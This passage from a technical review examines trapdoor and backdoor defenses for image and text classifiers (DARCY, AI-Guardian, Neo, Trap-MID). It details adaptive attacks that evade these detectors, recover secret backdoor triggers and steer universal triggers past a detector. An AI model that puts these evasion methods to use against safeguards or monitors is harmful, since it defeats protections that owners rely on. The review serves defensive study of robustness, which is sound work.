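Each figure comes from only 50 attacks. For a measured rate of 40 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and probably more, because the attacks in each group of ten share a model. Shan and colleagues also don't report the false positive rate for these tests. Similarity scores based on fewer neurons vary more, for benign images as well as attacks, so the owner may need a higher threshold to keep the false positive rate at 5 percent. If they left the threshold unchanged, some of the improvement may have come from wrongly flagging more benign images.

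Even if each attempt has only a 40 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Changing the neurons at run time can even help the attacker, because an image that fails against one set may pass against the next. As with the designers' earlier tests, the owner would have to block users after the first alarm.

Shan and colleagues called the results preliminary and did not claim to have fixed the defense. They said they had run out of time to explore the repairs or stronger attacks, and that much more work was needed. They also took Carlini's success as a sign that researchers should test their defenses harder against attacks tailored to them.

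### Why sampling may not help much

An attack that lowers the similarity across all the neurons also lowers it on most subsets of those neurons. For example, suppose a model has six neurons, a signature of (4, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1) and a detection threshold of 0.85. The detector randomly picks one of the 20 possible sets of three neurons. The table compares two attacks that look about equally safe from detection when the detector uses all six.

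| Attack | Activation vector | Similarity on all six neurons | Samples that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (4, 20, 4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.46 | 10 of 20 |
| Spread out | (1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4) | 0.47 | 2 of 20 |

The concentrated attack matches the signature at every neuron except the second. Half of the samples leave that neuron out, and on those its similarity to the signature is 1. The spread-out attack differs from the signature at every neuron. Only two samples expose it, the one containing all three neurons where the signature is 4 and the one containing all three where it is 1. On the other 18, its similarity is 0.49.

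The gap between the two kinds of attack widens with more neurons. A random sample of 5 percent of 512 neurons, or about 26, leaves out any given neuron 95 percent of the time, so it would nearly always expose an attack that depended on one neuron. But if the spread-out pattern continued across all 512 neurons, a sample of 26 would almost never contain only one kind of neuron.

An attacker who knows about the sampling can aim for the spread-out kind. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner assume that a white-box attacker knows the distribution of a defense's random choices but not the choice it will make for a particular input. That knowledge is enough here, because the attacker can draw many samples of neurons, average the similarity over them, and lower the average. The attacker can also check an image against fresh samples before submitting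 it, using an estimated signature if the true one is secret.

Shan and colleagues don't describe an attack of this kind. The drop from nearly 90 to 40 percent may therefore have occurred because their attacks didn't search for images that pass most samples, and such images may still be common. Some of the attacks may also have stopped just below the threshold, where a small change in similarity can trigger the detector.

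### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues set out to build a better attack on detectors in general, and trapdoors were one of their four test cases. They argue that detectors had withstood earlier attacks partly because those attacks used their perturbation budget inefficiently.

An attacker facing only a classifier has one difficult condition to meet, which is making the model assign the wrong label. Projection easily enforces the limit on the size of the change. A detector adds a second difficult condition, which no simple projection can enforce. Attackers had usually combined the two goals in a sum weighted by λ, as Carlini did in his first attack.

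Bryniarski and colleagues define the resulting problem as follows. Write the two conditions as $c_1(x') \le 0$ and $c_2(x') \le 0$. An altered image has perturbation waste if

$$c_1(x') < -\alpha < 0 \quad \text{but} \quad c_2(x') > 0$$

where α is a margin. In the earlier table of three altered images, image A had perturbation waste. Its similarity of 0.40 was well below the detection threshold of 0.85, but the model still gave it the correct label.

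Selective gradient descent avoids this by working on only one goal at a time. With *L* for the classification loss, *t* for the target label and *g* for the detector's score, each step follows

$$\begin{cases} \nabla L(f, x', t) & \text{if } f(x') \ne t \\ \nabla g(x') & \text{if } f(x') = t \end{cases}$$

This is the alternating rule from Carlini's 2020 attack, aimed at a particular label. Because the attack never adds the two gradients, it doesn't matter if one is much larger than the other.

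Orthogonal gradient descent also removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal. Carlini's earlier attack corrected only the steps that raised the classification loss. The 2021 version also corrects the steps taken against the detector, so they are less likely to restore the original label.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

Bryniarski and colleagues converted the designers' trained CIFAR-10 model from TensorFlow to PyTorch, another neural network library. For each image, they picked one of the nine wrong labels at random as the target. They counted an attack as successful only if the model assigned that label and the detector accepted the image.

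They tested two budgets, 0.031 (the usual 8/255) and 0.01 (about 2.6/255), on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Budget | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.01 | 100% | 93% |
| Orthogonal | 0.031 | 100% | 92% |
| Selective | 0.01 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Selective | 0.031 | 99.6% | 62.8% |

At the usual false positive rate of 5 percent, both attacks almost always succeeded, even with less than a third of the budget that the designers had allowed. The orthogonal correction mattered only when the detector was extremely strict. (The slight falls in success at the larger budget must come from the search, because any image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one.)

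The paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9 percent "even at a 50% false positive rate", which contradicts the 93 and 92 percent in the table. The higher figure would fit the orthogonal attack at a 5 percent false positive rate, so the 50% in the text may be a mistake. The discrepancy hardly matters to a model's owner, because a detector that rejected half of all benign images would be useless in practice and would still miss at least 92 percent of the orthogonal attacks.

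Bryniarski and colleagues compare their 100 percent success rate with a rate of 2 percent they attribute to the original paper. It's unclear where the 2 percent comes from. With a trapdoor on every label, Shan and colleagues report six detection rates on CIFAR-10, ranging from 94 to 100 percent depending on the attack, and none leaves exactly 2 percent undetected. The table also lists the 2 percent under a budget of 0.01, although the designers used 8/255 for attacks with a fixed budget.

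More importantly, those low success rates are for static attackers, who don't know about the trapdoor. The published paper had already reported that an informed attacker succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time against the basic defense and 40 percent against neuron sampling. Those tests used MNIST, so their results aren't directly comparable either, but they are a fairer starting point than 2 percent.

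The trapdoor detector also did worse than the other three detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked. The next table lists success rates at the budget of 0.01, using the higher one where they ran both attacks.

| Detector | What it examines | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | Similarity of activations to a signature | 100% | 93% |
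| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 98.8% | 54% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement between the model and a modified copy | 93.1% | 76.6% |
| Dense layer analysis | Activations, using a second trained network | 83% | 44.1% |

The comparison is rough because the steganalysis test used a different dataset and a detector that the attackers had rebuilt. Against dense layer analysis, selective descent succeeded 83 percent of the time at a 5 percent false positive rate, compared with 37.4 percent for orthogonal descent. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore warn against applying either attack without adapting it to the defense.

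### How much of the repair did they break?

Bryniarski and colleagues describe neuron sampling as part of the defense. In their description, the owner ignores the same random sample of neurons when computing the signature and when checking an input. They don't say how many neurons are ignored, and their description would fit a sample that the owner chooses once and keeps. The repair, however, depends on changing the sample while the model is in use.

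They also assume that the attacker has direct access to the detector. If that access included the current set of neurons, the attacker knew what the repair tries to hide. An attacker who knew only how the owner draws the set would be a fairer test of neuron sampling.

Another difficulty is that Shan and colleagues define the activation vector by default as the ten scores that go into the softmax function. The sampling rate that worked best on MNIST was five percent, which is half a neuron out of ten, so a detector that used only these scores could not have sampled at that rate. They had introduced sampling as a way to draw neurons from several layers, and Carlini likewise describes the repair as adding randomness and layers.

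Bryniarski and colleagues report no test with several trapdoors per label. This gap matters less, because the designers had found that extra trapdoors did not help much.

The designers confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector, so the attack probably didn't succeed because of a mistake in converting the model. However, Bryniarski and colleagues don't say which sampling settings the designers used for the check. When they presented the work at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2022, Bryniarski and colleagues again claimed to have reduced all four defenses to 0 percent accuracy with a 0 percent detection rate.

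The results are strong evidence that the trapdoored CIFAR-10 model has many adversarial examples that don't resemble the signature, even among images very close to the originals. They are weaker evidence about a detector that draws a new 5 percent of neurons for every input. The designers and the attackers have both released code, so other researchers could test that detector.

### Imitating benign images

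*Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) suggests another way around both repairs. Its attack looks for adversarial examples whose activations resemble those of benign images with the target label. Carlini's attacks had only moved activations away from the signature, without aiming for any particular pattern.

The attacker first submits adversarial examples to find out which ones the detector flags. The main search then moves the image's activation vector towards the average for benign images of the target label and away from the flagged examples. A further constraint keeps the vector within the range those benign images cover. He et al. call this a black-box attack. Since it uses the model's activations, the term presumably means the attacker can't see inside the detector.

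If the activations look benign across the whole layer, they should also look benign on most samples of neurons the owner might pick. Extra trapdoors shouldn't help much either, because a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also reject many genuine images of the label. A reversed detector, which rejects unusually low similarities, could have caught Carlini's most extreme examples, but it should have the same problem with this attack.

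He et al. report that their attack circumvented several configurations and variants of the trapdoor defense. The attack's weak point is its preparation, when the attacker has to set off the detector on purpose. A model owner who blocks accounts after an alarm would force the attacker to keep opening new ones.

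## Later uses of planted backdoors in image and text classifiers

Interest in planted backdoors continued after the breaks of 2020 and 2021. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists the trapdoor defense and repeats its designers' claim of robustness to adaptive attacks. Other researchers have adapted the backdoor to new uses. DARCY plants words instead of image patches to catch attacks on text classifiers. AI-Guardian uses a secret backdoor to restore the correct label of an attacked image. Neo trains different hidden data into each version of a model so that the owner can recognise attacks computed on a stolen version.

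### Words as trapdoors

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. They have to add or replace whole words. DARCY defends against UniTrigger, an attack from 2019 that looks for one short phrase *S* that makes the model assign label *L* to any text containing it:

$$\min_{S} \; -\sum_{i:\; y_i \neq L} \log f(S \oplus x_i)_L$$

The symbol ⊕ joins the phrase to a text $x_i$, and $f(\cdot)_L$ is the probability that the model gives to *L*. The attacker starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and swaps in the words that lower the loss most across a batch of texts. The resulting phrase, called a universal trigger, exploits weaknesses that the model picked up in ordinary training rather than a planted backdoor.

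In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020), Le, Park and Lee found that a two-word phrase cut a convolutional network's accuracy on movie reviews to 1.7 percent or less. In one example, putting "zoning zoombie" in front of "this movie is awesome" changes the predicted label from positive to negative.

Trapdoors should work better against universal triggers than against image attacks. An image attack has to fool the model on only one image, so it can settle in a local minimum of the loss that exists only near that image. A universal trigger, like a trapdoor, has to work on nearly every text, and a model probably has far fewer natural weaknesses of that kind.

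To protect a label, Le and colleagues choose one or more trapdoor words, add them to training texts that have other labels, and train the model to give those texts the protected label. For a film review classifier, they might add "queen gambit" to negative reviews and relabel those reviews as positive. As with images, a weight controls how much the trapdoored texts count relative to the clean ones. UniTrigger should then find the planted words or their close neighbours.

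### Choosing the words

The image trapdoors were patches of random noise, but random words did not always work as trapdoors for text. When the training data included many texts containing trapdoors, a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) sometimes failed to learn its task properly. Le and colleagues therefore searched for suitable words.

A trapdoor word should not contradict the label it protects. If "awful" protected the positive label, the model would have to learn two opposite meanings for the word. Words that protect the same label should be close in meaning, and words that protect different labels should be far apart so that the model doesn't confuse them. The search measures closeness in meaning with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

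First, the owner trains the model for one epoch, so that it has a rough idea of the labels but can still learn new associations. The owner then collects words that lie near the trapdoors already chosen for the label and away from those of other labels, and picks about 300 of them at random. Each candidate goes into texts with other labels, and the owner averages the model's last-layer outputs for the results. The word whose average least resembles the outputs for genuine texts of those other labels becomes the next trapdoor. The search adds one word per label in each round and never revisits a choice, which is why the paper calls it greedy. (The printed pseudocode leaves the candidate word out of the averaging step, which would give every candidate the same score. The formula in the text includes it.)

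For example, suppose the owner is protecting the positive label. If the model's outputs for negative reviews containing "table" have a similarity of 0.9 to its outputs for ordinary negative reviews, and those containing "charming" have a similarity of 0.4, the search picks "charming" because its similarity is lower. This rule should favour words that already push the model towards the protected label, so planting them deepens a weakness the model partly had already.

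The detector is a second, small network that uses the classifier's last-layer output to estimate whether a text contains a universal trigger. The owner trains it on texts with and without trapdoors. Le and colleagues prefer this to searching a text for the trapdoor words, because the attacker may find a neighbouring word instead. One such network covers all the trapdoors, whereas the image defense needs a signature and threshold for each.

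### How DARCY did in its own tests

The tests covered four datasets: two of film reviews, one of subjective and objective sentences, and one of news articles on four topics. They used three models with each dataset: a recurrent network, a convolutional network, and BERT, a larger model pretrained on a large amount of text. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across the twelve combinations of dataset and model.

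| Attack | One trapdoor per label | Five trapdoors per label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UniTrigger | 78.7–100% | 95.4–100% |
| UniTrigger, skipping the 20 best words in each round | 1.6–88.4% | 71.5–100% |

The second attacker knows nothing about trapdoors and simply skips the most promising words. This made the defense nearly useless when it had only one trapdoor. The 88.4 percent figure comes from a detector that also flagged 80.4 percent of benign texts, and the 1.6 percent figure equals the false positive rate of the detector that produced it. Using five trapdoors restored most of the protection. The small-step CW attack had exposed a milder form of the same weakness in image trapdoors.

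Le and colleagues write that the false positive rate against ordinary UniTrigger averaged below 1 percent, but the figures in their results table average 2.3 percent with one trapdoor and 3.1 percent with five.

Comparing DARCY with a simpler method that has no trapdoors shows how much the trapdoors contribute to detection. In the simpler method, the owner runs UniTrigger on their own model several times and trains a detector on the phrases it finds. Against ordinary UniTrigger, this detector reached AUCs of at least 0.93 on three of the four datasets but only 0.67 to 0.84 on the fourth, while DARCY with five trapdoors reached at least 0.94 on all four. When attackers skipped the best 20 words on the convolutional network, the simpler method scored between 0.62 and 0.81 and DARCY between 0.83 and 0.94. On BERT, however, the simpler method beat DARCY on one set of film reviews.

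(The paper's AUCs seem to describe a single threshold instead of the whole curve. They match half of one plus the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A detector that flags 50.4 percent of attacks and 0.8 percent of benign texts gets 0.748 by this formula, and the paper gives 74.8.)

Le and colleagues also tested a skilled attacker who knows about the trapdoors but does not have the detector. In a text version of signature estimation, this attacker runs UniTrigger ten times, treats the resulting phrases as likely trapdoors, trains a copy of the detector on them, and searches for a phrase that the copy accepts. The attack cut the detection rate to nearly zero when each label had one trapdoor. With more than five trapdoors per label, the rate was back to about 90 percent in most cases, and with ten or more it exceeded 98 percent.

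The extra trapdoors helped because UniTrigger kept finding the same few words, even from random starting phrases. The attacker's copy of the detector therefore learned to avoid only those words, and the next search hit a trapdoor the copy had missed. But an attacker could ban the words found so far and search again, finding a few more each time. In the paper's closest test of this, the attacker used a copied detector and also skipped the best words, which lowered detection by up to 20 percent with five or fewer trapdoors. The recurrent network and BERT did better than the convolutional network, for which Le and colleagues recommend 30 trapdoors per label.

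The oracle attacker has access to the detector and can include it in the search. Detection then fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors, although increasing the number from one to five made the drop smaller on the convolutional network. Le and colleagues conclude that access to the detector is key to attacking this kind of defense.

### Phrases the detector accepts

*Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the oracle attack. Its method, IndisUAT, draws on the image attack that made activations resemble those of benign images. IndisUAT searches for a universal trigger that changes the classifier's output but leaves the detector's largely unchanged.

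The attacker collects benign texts that the detector accepts and records the detector's average output for them. HotFlip, an existing technique, uses the classifier's gradients to suggest words that move a text towards the target label. For each suggested phrase, the attacker compares the detector's output with and without it, and discards the phrase if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold τ. The attacker keeps the remaining phrase that fools the classifier most strongly, then repeats the process. Two phrases produced this way were "wolken mitzi cops" and "crap generic depiction".

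Peng and colleagues set τ to 0.8. If the detector outputs two probabilities, one for "benign" and one for "adversarial", an ordinary text might get (1, 0). An output of (0.57, 0.43) has a similarity of 0.80 to that, so a phrase that passes the filter keeps the probability of "adversarial" at about 43 percent or less, and the detector still accepts the text. The attacker then stops optimizing against the detector and works only on fooling the classifier. This avoids the wasted optimization that Bryniarski and colleagues had found in earlier attacks on image detectors.

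The paper calls IndisUAT a black-box attack, but its algorithm takes both the classifier and DARCY's detector as inputs, and HotFlip needs gradients. This is close to the oracle case, in which DARCY had already done badly in its designers' tests. IndisUAT shows how completely DARCY can fail against an attacker with this access, but not whether it fails when the owner keeps the detector secret.

Each cell in the next table shows the share of attacks that a detector with five trapdoors flagged, followed by the detector's false positive rate.

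| Dataset | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 36.1% / 19.6% | 1.7% / 3.2% | 49.8% / 30.5% |
| Subjectivity | 48.5% / 10.3% | 9.2% / 10.1% | 57.6% / 56.9% |
| Sentiment Treebank | 53.5% / 50.9% | 8.2% / 3.4% | 100% / 100% |
| AG News | 28.6% / 11.6% | 6.4% / 8.3% | 32.4% / 13.1% |

On the convolutional network, the detector flagged attacks about as often as benign texts, and the attack cut accuracy from 75–87 percent to 1–33 percent. The detector could still partly distinguish attacks from benign texts on three of the four datasets with the recurrent network, and on two with BERT. With BERT, the detection rate rose on Sentiment Treebank because the detector flagged everything, although Peng and colleagues say that IndisUAT lowered the rate on every dataset.

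The exact figures are less reliable than the overall result. The false positive rate depends only on benign texts, so it should be the same for every attack. But for BERT on Movie Reviews, it was 13.0 percent in the UniTrigger test, 30.5 percent in the IndisUAT test and 99.4 or 99.5 percent in tests of three other attacks. This may be because Peng and colleagues trained a new detector for each test. Their version of DARCY also performed worse than the original, even against ordinary UniTrigger. With the recurrent network on AG News, it flagged 41.3 percent of benign texts in that test, compared with 6.8 percent in the original paper.

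The three other attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, replace important words in one text at a time and don't look for a universal phrase. DARCY could not distinguish the altered texts from benign ones on any model or dataset. These attacks reduced accuracy less than IndisUAT did on the two smaller networks, but on AG News they cut BERT's accuracy from 88 to about 25 percent, while IndisUAT cut it to 63. An attacker would not have needed IndisUAT or any knowledge of the trapdoors against that model. Le and colleagues had said that DARCY covers only UniTrigger and that they planned to extend it to other attacks.

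DARCY added more trapdoors to counter better-informed attackers, but Peng and colleagues found that this soon reduces accuracy. Fifty trapdoors lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by about 35 percent. Their attack still worked against BERT with 20 trapdoors.

### A backdoor that corrects the label

In *AI-Guardian*, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) found that when they stamped a backdoored model's trigger on an adversarial example, the trigger usually determined the output instead of the attack. This suggested that if the model's owner stamped a secret trigger on every incoming image, the backdoor might cancel any attack the image contained. AI-Guardian has no detector and doesn't try to attract attacks.

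An ordinary backdoor sends every stamped image to the same label, so the owner could not work out the true label from the output. Zhu and colleagues instead use what they call a bijection backdoor, which sends each true label to a different false one. The owner knows the pairing and can reverse it.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, writes the stamped image as

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M) \cdot Z$$

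*M* is 1 where the image shows and 0 where the pattern *Z* covers it. The owner trains the model *f* to give the correct label *y* for a clean image *x* and the false label *P*(*y*) for the stamped one. In use, the server returns

$$g(x) = P^{-1}\left(f(t(x))\right)$$

Suppose *P* maps 3 to 7 and 8 to 1, and a user submits a photograph of a 3. The server stamps it, the model outputs 7, and the server converts 7 back to 3. An attacker then alters the photograph so that the model classifies it as an 8 without the stamp. If the attack also worked on the stamped image, the model would output 1 and the server would return 8. AI-Guardian relies on the model still outputting 7 for the stamped image, so that the server returns 3.

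The attacker may know *f* and its gradients, but not the mask, the pattern or the pairing. The owner therefore expects the attacker to search on *f* without the stamp, and hopes that the resulting attack will fail once the server adds the stamp. This resembles the finding that attacks made on a clean image model rarely transferred to the trapdoored one, except that here both models have the same parameters and only the input differs.

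Zhu and colleagues report that AI-Guardian cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3 to 3.2 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 percent, and predictions took 0.36 percent longer. They also tried to recover the trigger with existing tools, including Neural Cleanse, but failed. They acknowledge that the owner must keep the trigger secure and that no theory guarantees the method works.

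### Recovering the stamp

Carlini built an attack specifically for this defense. It recovers *M*, *P* and *Z* in turn, using the published model *f* and the scores the defended system returns for each label.

To find the mask, the attacker submits a black image and then one image per pixel, with only that pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores exactly the same, the stamp must cover it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.

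The attacker can find the pairing without any queries. For each pair of labels, the attacker runs ten steps of PGD on *f* to look for one change that makes the model classify many images of the first label as the second. Ten steps are too few to find most such changes, but the owner has trained the model to classify 3s as 7s whenever the stamp is present, so the change from 3 to 7 is much easier to find than the others. The attacker therefore pairs each label with its easiest target.

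This step relies on attacks drifting towards a backdoor, which *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* also observed. Trapdoor defenses use that drift to lure attacks, but in AI-Guardian it only exposes part of the defender's secret.

Finally, the attacker finds a pattern *Z′* that makes their own copy of the system behave like the real one:

$$\min_{Z'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \left\| P^{-1}\left(f(t(x))\right) - P^{-1}\left(f(M \cdot x + (1-M) \cdot Z')\right) \right\| \,\right]$$

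The first term is the server's earlier answer, so gradient descent requires only the attacker's copy. Each query returns ten scores, so about 78 queries return roughly as many numbers as an MNIST image has pixels. The attacker can reuse the answers from the mask search. This comparison with the defended system also helps explain why general tools such as Neural Cleanse had failed where Carlini succeeded, since those tools use only the backdoored model.

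He trained 100 models to test each step, each with a new random mask, pairing or pattern, and recovered the secret perfectly every time. On the designers' own model, his full attack produced the chosen wrong label 92 percent of the time and reduced accuracy to zero. It changed each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, a standard limit for MNIST that the original paper had also used. He summarises the result as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent. The 8 percent is apparently the share of targeted attacks that failed. According to him, AI-Guardian's designers accept that the attack fools their defense.

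Recovering the secret gave the attacker only the same knowledge of the system as the owner, which was enough to compute gradients through the stamp and run an ordinary attack on *g*. This attack nearly always succeeded, which shows that the stamped model had as many adversarial examples within reach as any undefended one. Carlini likewise concludes that the scheme adds no robustness. AI-Guardian's protection came entirely from the attacker not knowing which function to attack.

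An owner could try to hide the secret better by having the server return only labels. Lighting one pixel would then almost never change the label, so the mask search as described would fail. But the attacker could still get the pairing from *f* alone. Carlini also mentions a version of the attack that makes no queries, which worked well but not as well as the published one. Returning less information would therefore make the attack harder, though probably not by enough.

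The original evaluation contained signs that its attacks were too weak. Attackers who replaced the central 90 percent of an image reportedly succeeded less than 15 percent of the time, and those who could change every pixel by 2.0, twice the full brightness range, succeeded at most 30 percent of the time. With a limit of 1.0, an attacker can already replace any picture with any other, so nearly every attack should succeed. In one test on MNIST, the success rate fell from 20 percent to under 10 percent when the limit rose from 0.75 to 1.0. The defense depended on the secret, but Carlini found no attempt in the paper to extract it through queries.

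The attack used no new ideas, and he wrote none of its code himself. He described each step to GPT-4, a large language model, and corrected its mistakes, though he thinks he would have been faster alone.

### Recognising attacks on a stolen model

The designers of the image trapdoors had suggested that an owner whose detector leaked could reset it. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) proposed a defense whose main purpose was recovery from leaks. Four of the paper's five authors had worked on the trapdoor paper. *Post-breach Recovery* argues that once attackers have a model and its defense, breaking them is "a question of when, not if", and it lists honeypot detection among the defenses that adaptive attacks have broken.

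The paper considers an owner who runs a model on a private server until someone breaks in and copies it. The thief can then spend as long as needed computing adversarial examples on the copy. The owner may be unable to gather new data to train a replacement, since one collection of 10,015 skin lesion images took 20 years to assemble. But a replacement trained on the old data will probably be similar enough to the stolen model that many of the thief's adversarial examples also fool it.

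Shan and colleagues' system, Neo, makes replacements that differ from the stolen model in a controlled way. For each version, the owner generates artificial images with a GAN, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other can't distinguish from real ones. The owner mixes these hidden images into the original training data. Every version still learns the same task, but its boundaries between labels are in slightly different places. Unlike trapdoors, these planted differences aren't meant to attract attackers.

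After a breach, the owner retires the stolen version and deploys the next one with a filter. The owner still has both versions, so the filter can compare an image's loss on each and reject the image if the gap is large. This relies on attacks overfitting to the model they were computed on. For example, an attack image might have a loss of 0.01 for its target label on the stolen version and 0.90 on the replacement, while a benign image might have losses of 0.10 and 0.12. The replacement would still give the attack's target label a probability of about 41 percent, which may be enough to produce the wrong answer. Shan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss gap for attacks computed on a leaked version.

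Neo's attacker has every leaked version and its filter, plus a small dataset like the owner's (10 percent of the original training data in the experiments). The version now in use remains secret, and the attacker can send it only a limited number of queries, so they have to guess how it will respond. This is a much weaker position than in the trapdoor tests, where Carlini, and Bryniarski and colleagues, could check at every step whether an image fooled the deployed model.

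Shan and colleagues measure success by the number of breaches a model's owner can recover from before attacks built on the leaked versions also work on the replacement. With Neo, owners could recover from 7 to 10 breaches on face recognition, object recognition and cancer classification tasks. The number was below one for existing methods that train several models to resist each other's attacks, when adapted to the same purpose. Shan and colleagues also tested Neo against seven adaptive attacks, based on two general strategies, which typically lowered the number by less than one.

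These results are much better than the trapdoors' results against informed attackers, but they come from attacks the designers ran themselves. The designers' first tests of the image trapdoors also looked good until Carlini tried other attacks. Neo's secrecy gives more reason for confidence, since attackers can't run the kind of direct search that broke the trapdoors on the version in use.

Each breach reduces that advantage. An attacker with one stolen version can only fit an attack to that version's peculiarities, but an attacker with eight can look for an image with similarly low loss on all of them. Such an image depends less on any one version's hidden data, so the ninth version will probably respond similarly and the filter will detect little difference. Shan and colleagues found that after about ten leaks, attackers could fool the next version and pass the filters with reasonable success.

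The count also holds only if the owner notices each breach. The paper suggests watching for warnings from intrusion detection systems, or for signs that someone is already attacking the model. Until the owner notices, the stolen version stays in service, and the thief can attack it with full knowledge of its parameters and filter.

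## Decoys against model inversion, model theft and jailbreaks

An adversarial image that falls into a trapdoor still fools the classifier, so the trapdoor offers no protection without a detector. Against some other attacks, a decoy can work even if nobody detects the attack, because it withholds what the attacker wants. A model inversion attack fails if it produces a planted pattern instead of a private photograph, and a jailbreak fails if the chatbot gives nonsense instead of dangerous instructions. Researchers have built decoys of this kind against both attacks. They have also built decoys against model theft that leave evidence in the stolen copy.

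### Hiding faces behind a trapdoor

A model inversion attack tries to recover what a classifier learned about its training data. Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on photographs of its staff, and an attacker gets hold of the model but not the photographs. The attacker trains a GAN on public photographs of other people, so that its generator *G* turns any list of numbers *z* into a realistic face. The attacker then looks for a face that the model assigns to a particular employee *y*:

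$$\min_{z} \; \ell(y, F_\theta(G(z))) + \lambda \, R(G(z))$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident that the face belongs to *y*. The second, *R*, penalizes unrealistic faces. If the search succeeds, the resulting face resembles the employee.

The attacker does all of this on their own computer, so the defender can't run a detector on the reconstructed faces. *Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) proposed a trapdoor that needs no detector. Each person in the training data gets a trigger, and the model learns to assign any face that carries the trigger to that person. A stranger's face with the employee's trigger then satisfies both terms of the attacker's formula, so the search can end there without recovering the employee's real features.

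The owner blends a trigger $k_y$ into the whole image *x*, using the formula that the image trapdoors applied inside their patches. Liu and Chen write the result as $\Pi_y(x)$. The blend ratio α, which corresponds to κ, is usually 0.02 instead of 0.1, so no brightness value can change by more than 5.1. The model then learns from clean and triggered images together:

$$\min_{\theta} \; (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y, F_\theta(T(x)))\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(y', F_\theta(T(\Pi_{y'}(x))))\right]$$

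Here *y* is the correct label, *y′* is a label the owner draws at random for each image, and β, usually 0.2, is the weight of the trapdoor. The function *T* randomly crops, rotates or flips the image. Without *T*, the trapdoor failed against the strongest attack in most training runs, probably because small shifts in the image destroyed the trigger.

The triggers also have to look natural, because the attacker's GAN penalises faces that don't. Liu and Chen therefore train a discriminator *D* to tell triggered images from clean ones, and adjust the triggers to fool it while still producing the right label:

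$$\min_{k} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log D(\Pi_{y'}(x)) + \ell(y', F_\theta(T(\Pi_{y'}(x))))\right]$$

Updating three things in every round makes training slow. It took 75 minutes, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

Liu and Chen also prove a theorem about when a decoy should appeal to the attacker:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_f(\Pi_y(X)\,|\,y)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_f(X\,|\,y)\right] + (\delta - \epsilon)$$

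The number δ measures how much more confidently the model labels triggered images than genuine photographs of the person. Here ε measures how much less natural the trigger makes an image, and is not a perturbation budget. If δ is larger than ε, triggered images are on average more likely pictures of *y* than the real ones, as judged by the model. (The paper defines ε as the divergence between the two sets of images, but the proof uses a different quantity, the average fall in an image's log-probability when the trigger is added. The theorem holds for the quantity used in the proof.) Liu and Chen acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that an attack will find the triggered images. The theorems about image trapdoors have the same limitation.

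### Results and informed attackers

The main tests used photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The table compares attack accuracy for an undefended model, the best of three earlier defenses, and Trap-MID. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier labels as the right person.

| Attack | No defense | Best earlier defense | Trap-MID |
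|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 14.3% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| KED-MI | 56.5% | 32.5% | 9.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.8% | 89.2% | 6.2% |
| LOMMA with GMI | 67.6% | 48.9% | 41.6% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | 79.5% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

The defense lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.2 to 81.4 percent. When Liu and Chen compared the faces from PLG-MI with the trapdoor signatures, 78.7 percent of the faces counted as triggered at a false positive rate of 5 percent. This is good evidence that the attack failed because it ended up in the trapdoor.

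LOMMA got around much of the protection without looking for trapdoors. It trains extra models to imitate the defended one and runs the search on all of them together. These imitations learn from ordinary photographs, which don't contain the triggers, so they learn little about the trapdoor. (The substitutes that Shan and colleagues trained did inherit it, but they learned from synthetic images.)

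The result against PLG-MI depends on how faint the trigger is. The attack's accuracy was 93.9 percent at a blend ratio of 0.05 but only 1.9 percent at 0.03. The square patches of the original trapdoor defense barely helped, leaving accuracy at 93.1 percent at best. But a trigger can be too subtle for a weaker attack to find. Random triggers that the owner never adjusted held KED-MI to 0.1 percent but failed almost completely against PLG-MI, while adjusted triggers let KED-MI reach 9.2 percent, so the owner has to guess how good the attacker's GAN is.

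Liu and Chen tested informed attackers, including one who knew only that the model contained trapdoors. This attacker averaged the activations of public photographs that the model assigned to the target person, and rewarded reconstructions for resembling the average. This raised the accuracy of the PLG-MI attack from 6.2 to 74.3 percent. Earlier work by He and colleagues had used much the same idea against image trapdoors.

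When the attacker also had the trapdoor signatures, the figure was 70.4 percent. Extra knowledge can't make the best possible attack worse, so this attack was probably not the best possible one. When the attacker had to use public photographs from a different collection, the figures were 0.9 percent for the ordinary attack, 21.9 percent for the attacker who knew that trapdoors existed, and 31.0 percent for the one who also had the signatures.

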